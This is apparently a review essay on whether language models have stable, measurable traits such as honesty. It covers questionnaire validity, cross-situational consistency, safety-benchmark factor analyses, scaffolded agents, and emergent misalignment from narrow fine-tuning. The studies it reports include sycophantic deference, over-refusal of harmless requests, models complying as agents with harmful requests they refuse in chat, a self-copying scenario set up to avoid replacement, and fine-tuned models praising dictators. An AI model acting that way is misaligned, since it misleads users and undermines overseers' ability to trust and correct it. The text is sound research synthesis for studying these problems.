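Behavioral tasks were biased too. If a tester always labels the risky lottery "B", a model that prefers the label "B" will seem to prefer risk. The models showed more bias on the risk instruments than on the personality inventory.

This bias is systematic, since a model tends to lean the same way, and by a similar amount, on questionnaires of the same type. Some models lean toward the top of the scale and others toward the bottom, so a general tendency to agree can't explain it. By the realist's definition, the bias is a real disposition with a limited range, but it isn't the trait the questionnaire is meant to measure.

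The percentages describe differences between models. If developers had made every model equally honest, honesty would account for none of the variation, and this test couldn't detect it. But most models in the personality data scored near the middle of the trait scale, which a strong shared trait would not produce. The ten commercial models' typical bias also matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness. A company using a leading commercial model should therefore expect less distortion than the headline figures suggest, though Meyer and colleagues still found substantial bias in models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4.

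Models can also answer consistently because they recognize what an item measures. Song and colleagues asked models which trait or value each item measured. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms, the models averaged 0.69 to 0.83 for questionnaire items and 0.09 for the real queries with their replies. The researchers then rewrote items to hide their purpose, changing "is talkative", for example, to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the personality questionnaire, the intended trait explained 49% of the variation in answers before the rewrite and 24% after. The effect on the values questionnaire was smaller and less certain. Developers train models to come across as helpful and harmless, and an item that names a virtue can prompt the answer that this training favors.

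### A questionnaire written for models

Many items on human questionnaires, such as "I like to go to parties", make little sense for a language model. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing too readily and adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers fell into five groups, which Contreras called responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The groups were highly consistent, and they reappeared when Contreras split the data in half or left out any one developer's models, though verbosity was much less stable without OpenAI's.

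To measure behavior, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary prompts. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of the replies on the same five qualities, and three language models rated all of them. The human and model ratings had an average correlation of 0.51, so they reflected real differences between models. The questionnaire scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

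| Quality | Questionnaire and human ratings | Human ratings and model judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |

Ratings by a limited number of people are noisy, which lowers their correlation with questionnaire scores. Even a perfect questionnaire can't correlate with the ratings by more than the square root of the ratings' reliability. The verbosity ratings had a reliability of 0.31, so the highest possible correlation was about 0.56, and the observed 0.40 is 71% of that. The guardedness ratings had a reliability of 0.62, which allows a correlation of nearly 0.8, yet the observed correlation was slightly negative. Observers could see which models were cautious, but the models' descriptions of themselves didn't match. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself a little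 less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

With only 25 models, the estimates for single qualities are very uncertain. The interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so even the one apparent success may be due to chance. The verbosity scale also kept few reverse-scored items, which leaves it open to response bias. The average across the five qualities is more reliable, and it rules out a moderate correlation.

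A correlation of 0.09 between the questionnaire and the conversation record would make the questionnaire nearly useless to the company. The earlier example assumed loadings of 0.8 for the record and 0.6 for the questionnaire, which gave the record about 2.4 times as much weight in estimating honesty. For the two to correlate at 0.09, the questionnaire's loading would have to be about 0.11, and the record would then get about 20 times as much weight. Contreras did not measure honesty, so this calculation illustrates the scale of the problem and is not an estimate for this assistant.

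On responsiveness, the questionnaire's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same models. The difference was barely statistically significant in a single test, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, a tester who relied on model judges alone would conclude that the questionnaire works, despite its weak correlation with people's ratings.

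### Narrow intentions and separate conversations

Psychologists wouldn't expect a broad trait to predict a single act very well. In people, the correlation between the two is rarely above about 0.20. A person's stated intention to exercise tomorrow is a better predictor of whether they will. The psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behavior uses questions about intentions that specify the act, its target, the setting and the time. People's intentions, measured this way, have a correlation of about 0.47 with their behavior.

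Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, applied the theory to 11 models and four tasks: the card game, sycophancy, honesty (well-judged confidence) and implicit bias (stereotyped associations between words). A Big Five item reads "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while a narrow item reads "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". For each model, the researchers varied the randomness of the output, the system prompt and the wording of the policy in question, and checked whether answers and behavior changed together.

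When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the narrow questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behavior in the first three tasks, which is within the usual human range. Including the implicit-bias task, where the correlation was negative, lowered the average to 0.25. Big Five scores predicted behavior no better than chance. Only 3 of 88 combinations of model, task and trait were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about four, and two of those three correlations were opposite to the expected direction.

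This seems to support using narrow questionnaires, but there are two possible explanations for it. One is common-cause coupling, in which some stable state of the model shapes both its answers and its behavior. The other is context priming, in which the answers influence the behavior because they are still in the text the model is working from. For example, a model that has just written that it will flip cards carefully is continuing a text in which the player is careful.

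Putting the questions and the task in separate conversations distinguishes these explanations, because the model can't see its earlier answers while doing the task. A common cause would still link its answers and its behavior, but priming could not. The table gives the correlations and how closely the model's behavior matched between the two arrangements.

| Task | Answers and behavior, same conversation | Answers and behavior, separate conversations | Behavior in one arrangement and the other |
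| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty (well-judged confidence) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking (card game) | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Priming was clearest for sycophancy. The models' answers about themselves were fairly stable, but their behavior changed when those answers were no longer in the conversation. Some models reversed, deferring to the user in the conditions where they had previously held firm. A tester who asked about sycophancy and then measured it in the same conversation would have concluded that the questionnaire predicted behavior.

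Implicit bias, by contrast, hardly changed between arrangements, and its correlation with models' stated intentions stayed negative. The more strongly a model said it intended to avoid stereotypes, the more stereotyped its associations were. A forecaster who knew this could use the answers by predicting the opposite of what they suggested, but anyone who took them at face value would be misled.

Honesty is the most encouraging result for the company, since most of the correlation remained. Kocielnik and colleagues provisionally attribute it to a common cause, but their honesty task measured confidence in factual answers, not lying for gain. Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across all the tasks combined. The separate conversations also used the same system prompt and settings, so part of the common cause may be those settings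 rather than the model. A company that asks an assistant about itself under one set of instructions and deploys it under another loses the part of the correlation that comes from shared settings.

Persona descriptions made the models' answers about themselves more stable from one conversation to the next, but did not restore a lost correlation with behavior in any of the models. For honesty, the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

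Priming may still help control a model. In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) had models state their personality, say which of their traits the situation involved and work out how to act consistently, all before making a decision. This narrowed the gap between self-description and behavior in 12 of the 13 models for which they could compare results. The company could similarly have the purchasing agent restate its commitment to honesty before each e-mail. But the statement would then work as an instruction, and the company would have to check the e-mails to see whether it had any effect.

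### No trait, a bad instrument or too broad a trait

A low correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its behavior can mean that the model lacks the trait, that the questionnaire doesn't measure it, or that the trait is real but too broad to predict that behavior. If the model lacks the trait, a company can only sample the behavior it cares about. If the questionnaire is at fault, the company should measure the trait another way. If the trait is too broad, the company should ask narrower questions or look at more behavior.

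There is strong evidence that flaws in the questionnaires are part of the problem. Response bias and recognizable items both distort the answers, and rewriting the items to hide their purpose raised the average agreement between questionnaires and reply probabilities. But Contreras used items suited to models, about half of them reverse items, and still found a correlation with behavior close to zero. Contreras also found that models' ratings of statements and their choices between described scenarios produced unrelated rankings of the models, even when both concerned the same kind of behavior. So the problem may be asking a model about itself at all, whatever the items are about.

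The behavioral task can also be a poor measure. To address this, Yang and colleagues kept only the 11 tasks on which people's behavior matched their own questionnaire answers, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.54. Across the five traits, the average squared gap between a person's questionnaire score and behavioral score was 0.445, which corresponds to about two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale. In one family of models this figure rose with size, from 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter version to 1.54, or about one and a quarter points, for the largest. Choosing tasks for their fit with human answers makes people look more consistent than they would on new tasks, so the comparison favors people somewhat. Still, a task that matches people's answers but not a model's is evidence that poor tasks aren't the whole explanation for the model's mismatch.

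Breadth is a serious possibility for the Big Five, and a tester can check it by averaging. Suppose a real trait has a correlation of 0.20 with each of 25 behaviors that have nothing else in common. Its correlation with their average is

0.20 × √25 / √(1 + 24 × 0.04) = 0.71

A questionnaire that correlates at 0.8 with the trait would correlate at 0.16 with any single behavior and at 0.57 with the average of the behaviors. If there were no trait, the correlation with the average would stay near zero however many behaviors the tester averaged.

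Averaging also greatly reduces the number of models a study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.16 at the 5% significance level, a study needs about 300 models. For a correlation of 0.57, about 22 is enough. With 16 models and one practical task per questionnaire, the comparison by Jung and colleagues was too small to rule out the weak links that are normal in people. Contreras averaged over 20 prompts and the questionnaire still predicted little, which counts against breadth as the explanation for the weak prediction of those five qualities.

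The evidence that models lack a trait is stronger for some behaviors than for others. In Contreras's data, people and model judges largely agreed about which models were guarded, so the models' behavior differed consistently, at least over those prompts, but the questionnaire did not detect the difference. For sycophancy, Kocielnik and colleagues found no stable pattern for a questionnaire to detect, because the behavior changed with the arrangement of the conversation.

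A tester could write questionnaire items about honesty at three levels: in general, toward outsiders, and in price negotiations. Half the items would be reverse-scored, none would make its purpose obvious, and each model would answer them in conversations separate from the behavioral tests. Those tests would put the same models in 25 kinds of situations where lying would be advantageous.

| Result | Explanation it supports |
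| --- | --- |
| General items predict average honesty but not any single situation. | The trait is real but too broad for a specific forecast. |
| Only the negotiation items predict honesty in negotiations. | The model has a narrower tendency, and its answers reflect it. |
| Honesty in one situation goes with honesty in others, but no items predict it. | There may be a trait, but the questionnaire doesn't measure it. |
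| Honesty in one situation doesn't go with honesty in others, and no items predict it. | There is probably no general trait of honesty to measure. |

Nobody has yet run this study on lying to a third party for gain. The last two rows differ only in how the models behave, so the tester can't find out which one is true by improving the questionnaire.

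## Whether behavior in one situation predicts behavior in another

To find out whether models have a general trait of honesty, a tester has to compare how honestly they behave in different kinds of situations. Psychologists call the correlation between behavior in different situations cross-situational consistency, and they have measured it in people for about a century.

### The human benchmark

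In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in classrooms, at home, in party games and in athletic contests. Children who cheated in one setting were only slightly more likely to cheat in another, and the average correlation between two different tests was a little over 0.20. In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hartshorne and May concluded that children's honesty is mostly a collection of habits tied to particular situations.

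Walter Mischel extended this criticism to traits in general in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He found that correlations between people's behavior in different situations seldom exceeded 0.30. Later "situationists" pointed to experiments in which trivial circumstances changed how people treated others. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) describes two in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful. Critics doubt some of these experiments, or reply that a trait can include responding differently to different situations.

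Seymour Epstein gave a different reply in 1979, arguing that a single act is a poor measure of a person for the same reason a single question is a poor exam. He had students record their feelings and behavior every day for several weeks. Records from one day predicted those from another poorly, but averages over many days often correlated with each other at around 0.80.

### What averaging can and can't do

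Suppose that behavior in any two situations correlates at r. If a tester averages over n situations, the average correlates with an average over n other situations, and with behavior in one new situation, as follows:

average with average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

average with one new situation = r × √n / √(1 + (n − 1) × r)

Hartshorne and May's figure was close to 0.20. With r = 0.20 and 20 situations, the first formula gives 4 / 4.8, or 0.83, and the second gives 0.89 / 2.19, or 0.41.

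| Situations in the average | Correlation with an equally long average | Correlation with one new situation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Epstein and Mischel were therefore each right about the question he asked. People differ reliably in how they behave on average, but even a perfect measure of someone's average behavior is a weak predictor of what they will do on a particular occasion. The values in the last column can't exceed the square root of r, because the remaining variation comes from the new situation, not from too little testing.

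If scores follow a normal distribution, an assistant that is above average over 20 situations has about an 81% chance of being above average over the next 20. Its chance of being above average in one new situation is about 63%, compared with 50% by chance.

Which column matters depends on who is using the prediction. An insurer that covers thousands of assistants in all kinds of jobs can use averages. The company is putting one assistant into one job, and its suppliers gain nothing from the assistant's honesty elsewhere. Many safety claims resemble the company's case because they concern a particular system or a rare and serious failure. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) distinguish average-case alignment, which their method measures, from worst-case alignment, which covers rare catastrophic failures and deliberate attacks. They think the average case gets too little attention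 and matters most when many AI agents interact.

With language models, a tester can also find out why r is low by running every situation many times. Each situation may have a steady effect of its own, or a single run may be a noisy sign of how the assistant usually behaves there. Dividing the observed correlation by the reliability of a single run (the correlation between two runs of the same situation) gives the correlation between the assistants' usual rates. If the reliability is 0.25, an observed correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.80, which means the assistants' usual rates are very consistent across situations. If the reliability is 0.90, it becomes only 0.22.

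Running a model repeatedly in the same situation can't replace testing it in different kinds of situation. Mischel objected that Epstein had mostly shown that people are stable over time, and people can be stable over time yet behave differently in different kinds of situation.

### If this situation, then that behavior

Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed in 1995 that a person's consistency lies in how their behavior varies from one situation to another. They drew on observations of children at a summer camp. One child might become aggressive when an adult warned him but not when other children teased him, while another did the reverse. These patterns, which Mischel and Shoda called "if … then …" profiles, were fairly stable over the summer.

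The invented figures below show how often two assistants lie in three kinds of situation.

| Situation | Assistant A | Assistant B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lie would calm an angry customer | 6% | 0% |
| A lie would hide the assistant's own mistake | 3% | 3% |
| A lie would save the company money | 0% | 6% |

Both assistants lie 3% of the time on average, so they would get the same score on a single measure of honesty, but the company should prefer A for a purchasing job. Among assistants like these, those that are more honest with angry customers would be less honest about money. A tester who saw this negative correlation might conclude that the assistants' behavior is unpredictable, although each one follows its own profile exactly.

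Mischel and Shoda explained such profiles by a stable system of expectations, goals and feelings, with different situations activating different parts of it. So they thought something real lay behind behavior, but they didn't think it took the form of a few broad traits. Their approach suits an assistant well, but a profile helps a forecaster only if it includes the situation in question, or one that affects the assistant in the same way.

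### Three factors in eight safety tests

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a joint project with the UK's AI Security Institute, is the largest analysis of whether models behave consistently. It tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test prompts), with 5,255 prompts in all. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Others test whether it refuses harmless ones, or whether it repeats common falsehoods.

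Their statistical model extends the Rasch model by giving each prompt a discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a safe answer changes with the model's ability:

chance of a safe answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

This gave every model one ability score per benchmark. The researchers then ran a factor analysis on the eight scores of the 134 models with complete data. A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models and fitted the data badly, while three factors explained 77%.

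| Factor | Benchmarks | Method of scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | A language model as judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A smaller trained scoring model |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching fixed phrases |

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test refusal of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had a correlation of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, on which models score well by answering harmless requests that look harmful. Much of the apparent safety on the first two benchmarks is therefore a general readiness to refuse. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01, so a company can't predict how truthful an assistant is from how strictly it refuses harmful requests.

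The last column of the table shows that the three factors line up exactly with three scoring methods, so part of what the benchmarks in a group share may be how they were scored. This could explain why Do-Not-Answer, which tests refusals, was grouped with truthfulness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries, not established traits, and say they can't clearly tell from the data whether there are two factors or three.

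The 0.89 is also a correlation between averages over hundreds of prompts. With 300 prompts in each average, a correlation of 0.03 between single prompts would be enough to produce a correlation of about 0.90 between the averages. But single refusals seem to be more consistent than that. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten prompts chosen to suit each model ranked new models almost the same way as the full benchmark, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. Ten prompts that correlated with one another at 0.20 would reach only about 0.85. So models appear to be more consistent within one kind of test than Hartshorne and May's children were across their tests.

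### One benchmark, several tendencies

Even the refusal of harmful requests may not be a single tendency. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined 81 models' answers to 398 HarmBench prompts, starting from Borsboom and colleagues' causal definition of validity. If a single tendency to refuse causes the answers, one number per model should be enough to predict them.

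They fitted statistical models to 80% of the answers and predicted the rest. Their best model with one number per language model gave the actual answer a probability of about 72% (a geometric mean, calculated from their error measure). A model with three numbers per language model gave it about 77%. The three numbers measured how much a language model tended to refuse direct requests, refuse requests embedded in a longer text, and decline to reproduce copyrighted material. Using seven numbers, one for each type of harm, was not usefully better than using three.

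In their other test, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models answered some prompts differently even when the models had equal overall refusal scores. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers matched the models separately on each type of request. One would expect this if the overall score mixes several tendencies that developers have trained to different degrees, though the researchers don't rule out other differences between developers.

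In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of safety tests in general. They say it makes little sense to check one benchmark against another, because the benchmarks cover different harms rather than a single underlying competence.

### Measuring a propensity and predicting new tasks

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues deal with the situation in another way, by building it into the measurement. In their model, a language model has one level of a propensity such as risk aversion, and each task has a lower and an upper limit between which that level is helpful:

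chance of success = S(a × (level − lower)) × S(a × (upper − level)) / S(a × half-width)²

S is the logistic function, S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and a sets how steeply the chance of choosing well falls at the limits. In their earlier example of a choice between $10 for certain and two gambles, the limits on risk aversion are −3 and 1. Their formula gives a value of about 1.65 for a with these limits, so a model with risk aversion −1 is sure to choose well, while a model at 1 does so 54% of the time and a model at 2 only 17%. One fixed level of risk aversion thus leads to different behavior in different tasks, as in an "if … then …" profile, except that a single number generates the whole profile.

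Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested 12 models on four propensities. They ran each model with seven system prompts, which pushed it to varying degrees in one direction or the other, and also without one. In most cases the measured level followed the prompts closely, with a correlation of 0.9 or more. The models differed a good deal when unprompted. Llama 3.2 had a level of −2.79 on risk aversion, which is extremely reckless, while a small DeepSeek model had a level of 1.10.

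To test whether any of this improves forecasts, the researchers trained a program to predict which questions each model would answer correctly on six existing benchmarks, none of them designed to test a propensity. One version used only information about which of 18 abilities each question called for. The other also used ratings of how strongly the question invited risk-taking, sociability or answering beyond one's knowledge. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the extra information improved predictions by 0.0015 when the program had trained on questions from all six benchmarks, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the program had to predict results on a benchmark it had never seen, the gain was 0.019, and predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models (p = 0.007).

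The propensities helped only slightly with new tasks. The gain of 0.019 means that, given one question the model gets right and one it gets wrong, the program puts them in the right order about two more times per hundred pairs. These forecasts are about whether the model answers correctly, and the added information describes the questions more than the model. The results therefore don't show that a measured propensity would predict whether a model will lie to a supplier.

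Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) published a larger set of tests in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, with rubrics and more than 8,000 items for 28 propensities, but they have not yet used it to estimate how strongly any model shows these propensities. Honesty is not among the 28. The closest are Machiavellianism and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to speak on matters one knows nothing about.

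### How much belongs to the model and how much to the prompt

If a system prompt can change a propensity so easily, an assistant's character may come only partly from the model. Chang and colleagues measured this by combining five models with five personas (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate) and having the 25 combinations answer questions from an online forum. The same combinations then judged one another's answers against a written set of values, with more weight given to judges whose own answers scored well. The persona explained 79% of the variation in the final scores and the model 21%.

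Chang and colleagues take the 21% as a sign that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. If we treat it as a correlation between one model's scores under two randomly chosen personas, it is about the same as the figure for children's honesty. But the share depends on which personas are used. With five mild variations on "be helpful", the model would have accounted for a larger share.

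The 21% also understates the model's importance when a company compares assistants under its own fixed instructions. The persona is then constant, so any differences must come from the models and from chance. But the two shares add up to 100%, leaving no separate share for differences in how models react to the same persona. If those differences are large, the best assistant under a neutral prompt may not be the best one under "get the lowest price".

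### Irrelevant details and changing contexts

Shaw and colleagues tested material that, unlike a persona, shouldn't change a model's behavior. They collected 60 short texts and pictures that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant but irrelevant to any moral question, such as a description of a foul smell. They placed each one before moral test questions from three existing collections and tested four models, three of them small.

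In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run accident, unpleasant texts lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the right action by more than 30 percentage points on average. That model did worse after any added text, even a pleasant one. Unpleasant texts generally had a smaller effect in the same direction on the other models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the only large model, changed the least, and the added texts had no statistically significant effect on it in either collection that asked for a verdict on other people's behavior. This suggests that more capable models are less affected, but one large model is not enough to establish that.

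*PTCBench* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested contexts that might reasonably matter. The researchers told models that they were in one of six places, such as a bar or an office, or had just been through one of six life events, such as a divorce or the loss of a job. The models then filled in a Big Five questionnaire, so the results have the weaknesses of questionnaire scores already described. The scores hardly changed between runs without any context, but adding a location lowered GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score by about 2 points on a scale that goes up to 60.

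The researchers also tested two agent frameworks running on GPT-4o-mini. An agent framework is software that gives a model instructions, memory and tools for working through a task. In AutoGen, one of the two, conscientiousness fell by almost 20 points in several locations. The model's weights were unchanged, so the extra instability came from what the framework added. Some of it may be role-play, because the prompts told the models to take the context into account. But a buyer who had tested only the bare model would not have known about it.

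### One quantity behind many answers

The best evidence of consistency is about beliefs, not traits. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether one number could account for everything a model says and decides about a given case. They tested nine models in three areas: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment had the larger result. Each model gave 16 separate answers for each of 500 cases per area, some of them probability estimates and the rest decisions.

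Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. For example, a tester might tell a model to act if the chance of kidney disease is above one third, tell it that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer it a bet that gains two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. A model with a steady belief about the chance of disease should give the same answer each time.

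Smolin and Wilder inferred the belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest:

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of the belief − log-odds of the threshold)

If a model's belief is 50%, the threshold is one third and α is zero, the model acts 67% of the time when β is 1 and 97% of the time when β is 5. A model with a high β therefore acts consistently on its belief, and the strongest models came close to doing so. Given two cases, the inferred belief ordered their answers correctly 80–95% of the time. The predictions stayed accurate for a wording, or a whole area, that the researchers left out when fitting the equation. The weaker models were much less predictable, and many needed a higher probability to act when the problem was posed as a bet.

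Smolin and Wilder defend talk of beliefs "purely [in] predictive terms", and allow that a skeptic could accept every result and still deny that models believe anything. Their results are good evidence for this instrumentalism, but not for a trait. A trait such as honesty is supposed to stay the same, while the estimate inferred for the model differs from case to case. The way the model turns its estimate into a decision does carry over from one area to another.

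The result could still help a tester who is looking for lies. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker doesn't believe it. If the assistant tells a supplier that a cheaper offer exists, the tester could ask it in other ways, without the supplier present, how likely such an offer is. But a model's belief depends partly on the conversation. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their probability estimates depended on which piece of reasoning they had just written. The tester should therefore ask these questions in a copy of the actual exchange with the supplier, not in a new conversation.

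Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. For each Big Five trait, they looked for a feature that distinguishes high-trait from low-trait reactions to the same situation. The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active in 347 of 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of 500 careless ones. When they strengthened or weakened such a feature, the model's advice in a separate set of situations shifted accordingly, and so did its behavior in tests of social skill.

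That intervention is the right kind of test for a common cause, because one change inside the model altered many kinds of behavior together. But the researchers studied only one model, with eight billion parameters, and did not test honesty. Also, a feature that can change behavior when someone turns it up may not be what causes that behavior the rest of the time.

### Describing a situation and acting in it

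Most of the tests above describe a situation and ask the model to respond. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are a poor guide to how the same model behaves as an agent, when software called a scaffold connects it to tools, memory and a stream of outside information. They see four differences between answering a questionnaire and acting as an agent.

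Tests and agents give a model different inputs. A tester might tell a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow, mention that it could secretly copy itself, and ask whether it would. An agent would find the same facts scattered among lunch plans, emails and files, and nobody would point out that it had a choice to make. A test also offers a few ready-made options, while an agent puts together its own course of action from many small steps, each of which may look harmless. An agent gets feedback and adapts over a long period, whereas a test usually ends after one answer. Finally, an agent's scaffold changes how the model works through a problem, for instance by making it plan or by storing notes.

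Models often change their answers when a tester makes trivial changes to the wording, so an answer to one description of a scene may not hold for another description of the same scene. Experiments give more direct evidence that behavior in one situation may not predict behavior in another. Models that usually refuse a harmful request in a chat often carried it out as agents.

The best reply is that a test can still be useful when the rate of bad behavior changes between situations. Suppose three assistants refuse 99%, 97% and 90% of harmful requests in a chat, and 70%, 60% and 30% of them as agents. The chat results greatly overstate how often the assistants refuse as agents, but they rank the assistants correctly, so a buyer could still use them to choose well. Evidence that the order changes would refute the tests, but the experiments on refusals mainly show that the rates change. Some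 of the other evidence is about ability. One scaffold raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%, which shows that scaffolds make models more capable but not whether they make them less honest.

This reply supports using scenario tests to compare models. It doesn't help a company that needs to know whether an assistant is honest enough, because a ranking doesn't show how honest any of the models is. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary, that the question is open, and that scenario tests may be valid for models used only in a chat. They want anyone who applies such a test to agents to show first that it works on models known to misbehave. For a purchasing agent, a tester could take an assistant deliberately trained to mislead suppliers and check whether the scenario test detects the deception.

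The purchasing agent falls between the two settings. It mostly writes e-mails, as a chat assistant writes replies, but it also remembers earlier exchanges, looks up prices and pursues a goal for weeks. Its first e-mail to a supplier is probably similar enough to a described scenario for a test to be informative, but its twentieth, written after the supplier has twice refused a discount, is much less similar.

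### What needs a trait and what needs only a pattern

None of the successful forecasts in this research depends on traits being real. HarmBench scores would predict SORRY-Bench scores just as well if the two were linked only because developers train for both, or even because of the judge. An instrumentalist can also treat the gains from propensities and the predictions from beliefs as regularities, without taking a view on their cause. The forecasts do depend on the pattern staying stable, which it did most clearly in the stronger models and within one kind of task.

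Predicting behavior in a kind of situation where no pattern has been recorded requires a real common cause. Zhang and colleagues come closest to showing one. The factor analyses are evidence against the broadest candidate, a single safety trait, because one factor left more than half of the variation unexplained. They are compatible with narrower traits such as strictness about harmful requests, although Stewart and colleagues found that even this trait splits further.

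Some results are a problem for both realists and instrumentalists. If an irrelevant paragraph can move a small model's moral choices by 30 points, a realist has to say that the model's disposition holds only in a very narrow range of conditions, and an instrumentalist can't use the model's score to predict its choices when a prompt contains such a paragraph. AutoGen raises the same problem, as do the models that refused in a chat but complied as agents. In these cases the evidence came from one setup and the forecast was for another. The company can avoid part of this problem by testing the assistant with the finished product's instructions, memory and tools.

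## Whether a trait trained in one setting appears in others

The company's clean record fits both an assistant with one mechanism for telling the truth and an assistant with separate habits for product questions, refunds and complaints. Further training can help distinguish the two. Suppose a developer rewards a copy of the assistant only for misleading customers about refunds. If its habits are separate, it should still answer product questions truthfully. If it starts to mislead people about products too, the training has changed something that both kinds of behavior share.

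A correlation across finished models is weaker evidence than a training experiment, because developers can produce the correlation by training for several things at once. In an experiment, the researcher knows what the training rewarded. But a model uses the same weights for everything, so training on one task can accidentally change how it does others. To support realism, an experiment therefore has to show that the trait itself spreads. For example, training an assistant to be dishonest about refunds should make it more dishonest elsewhere, not just worse at arithmetic.

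### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a finished language model by training it further on a small set of examples, 6,000 pieces of code with security flaws. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues instead presented the same code as material for a security course. The effect therefore can't be explained by the content of the code, but it might be explained by what the code implied about its author.

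The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide to how far the effect spread.

Both rates come from a second model that scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which keeps gibberish out of the count. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that such rates change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and that they don't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the contrast with the security course.

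Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment without using code, by fine-tuning models from three developers on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which summarizes this work, notes that a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so the fine-tuning doesn't simply remove the model's earlier safety training.

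### Looking for the shared cause

If one thing inside the model causes a trait to spread to new settings, different kinds of narrow training should change that same thing. Consistent with this, *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues trained models on different narrow datasets and found that they shifted in nearly the same internal direction.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used sparse autoencoders to study the internal features of four openly available models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. When they strengthened single features in models without this training, up to 62% of the answers became misaligned. Adjusting features in the misaligned models brought them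 back almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf looked for the cause in a model with 14 billion parameters before anyone had fine-tuned it to misbehave. The model read the same reply twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of them as cautious. Because the reply was identical, the difference in the model's internal activity had to come from who it took the speaker to be. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated subject areas, including code and sports, and found that the differences overlapped across subject areas about 650 times as much as expected by chance.

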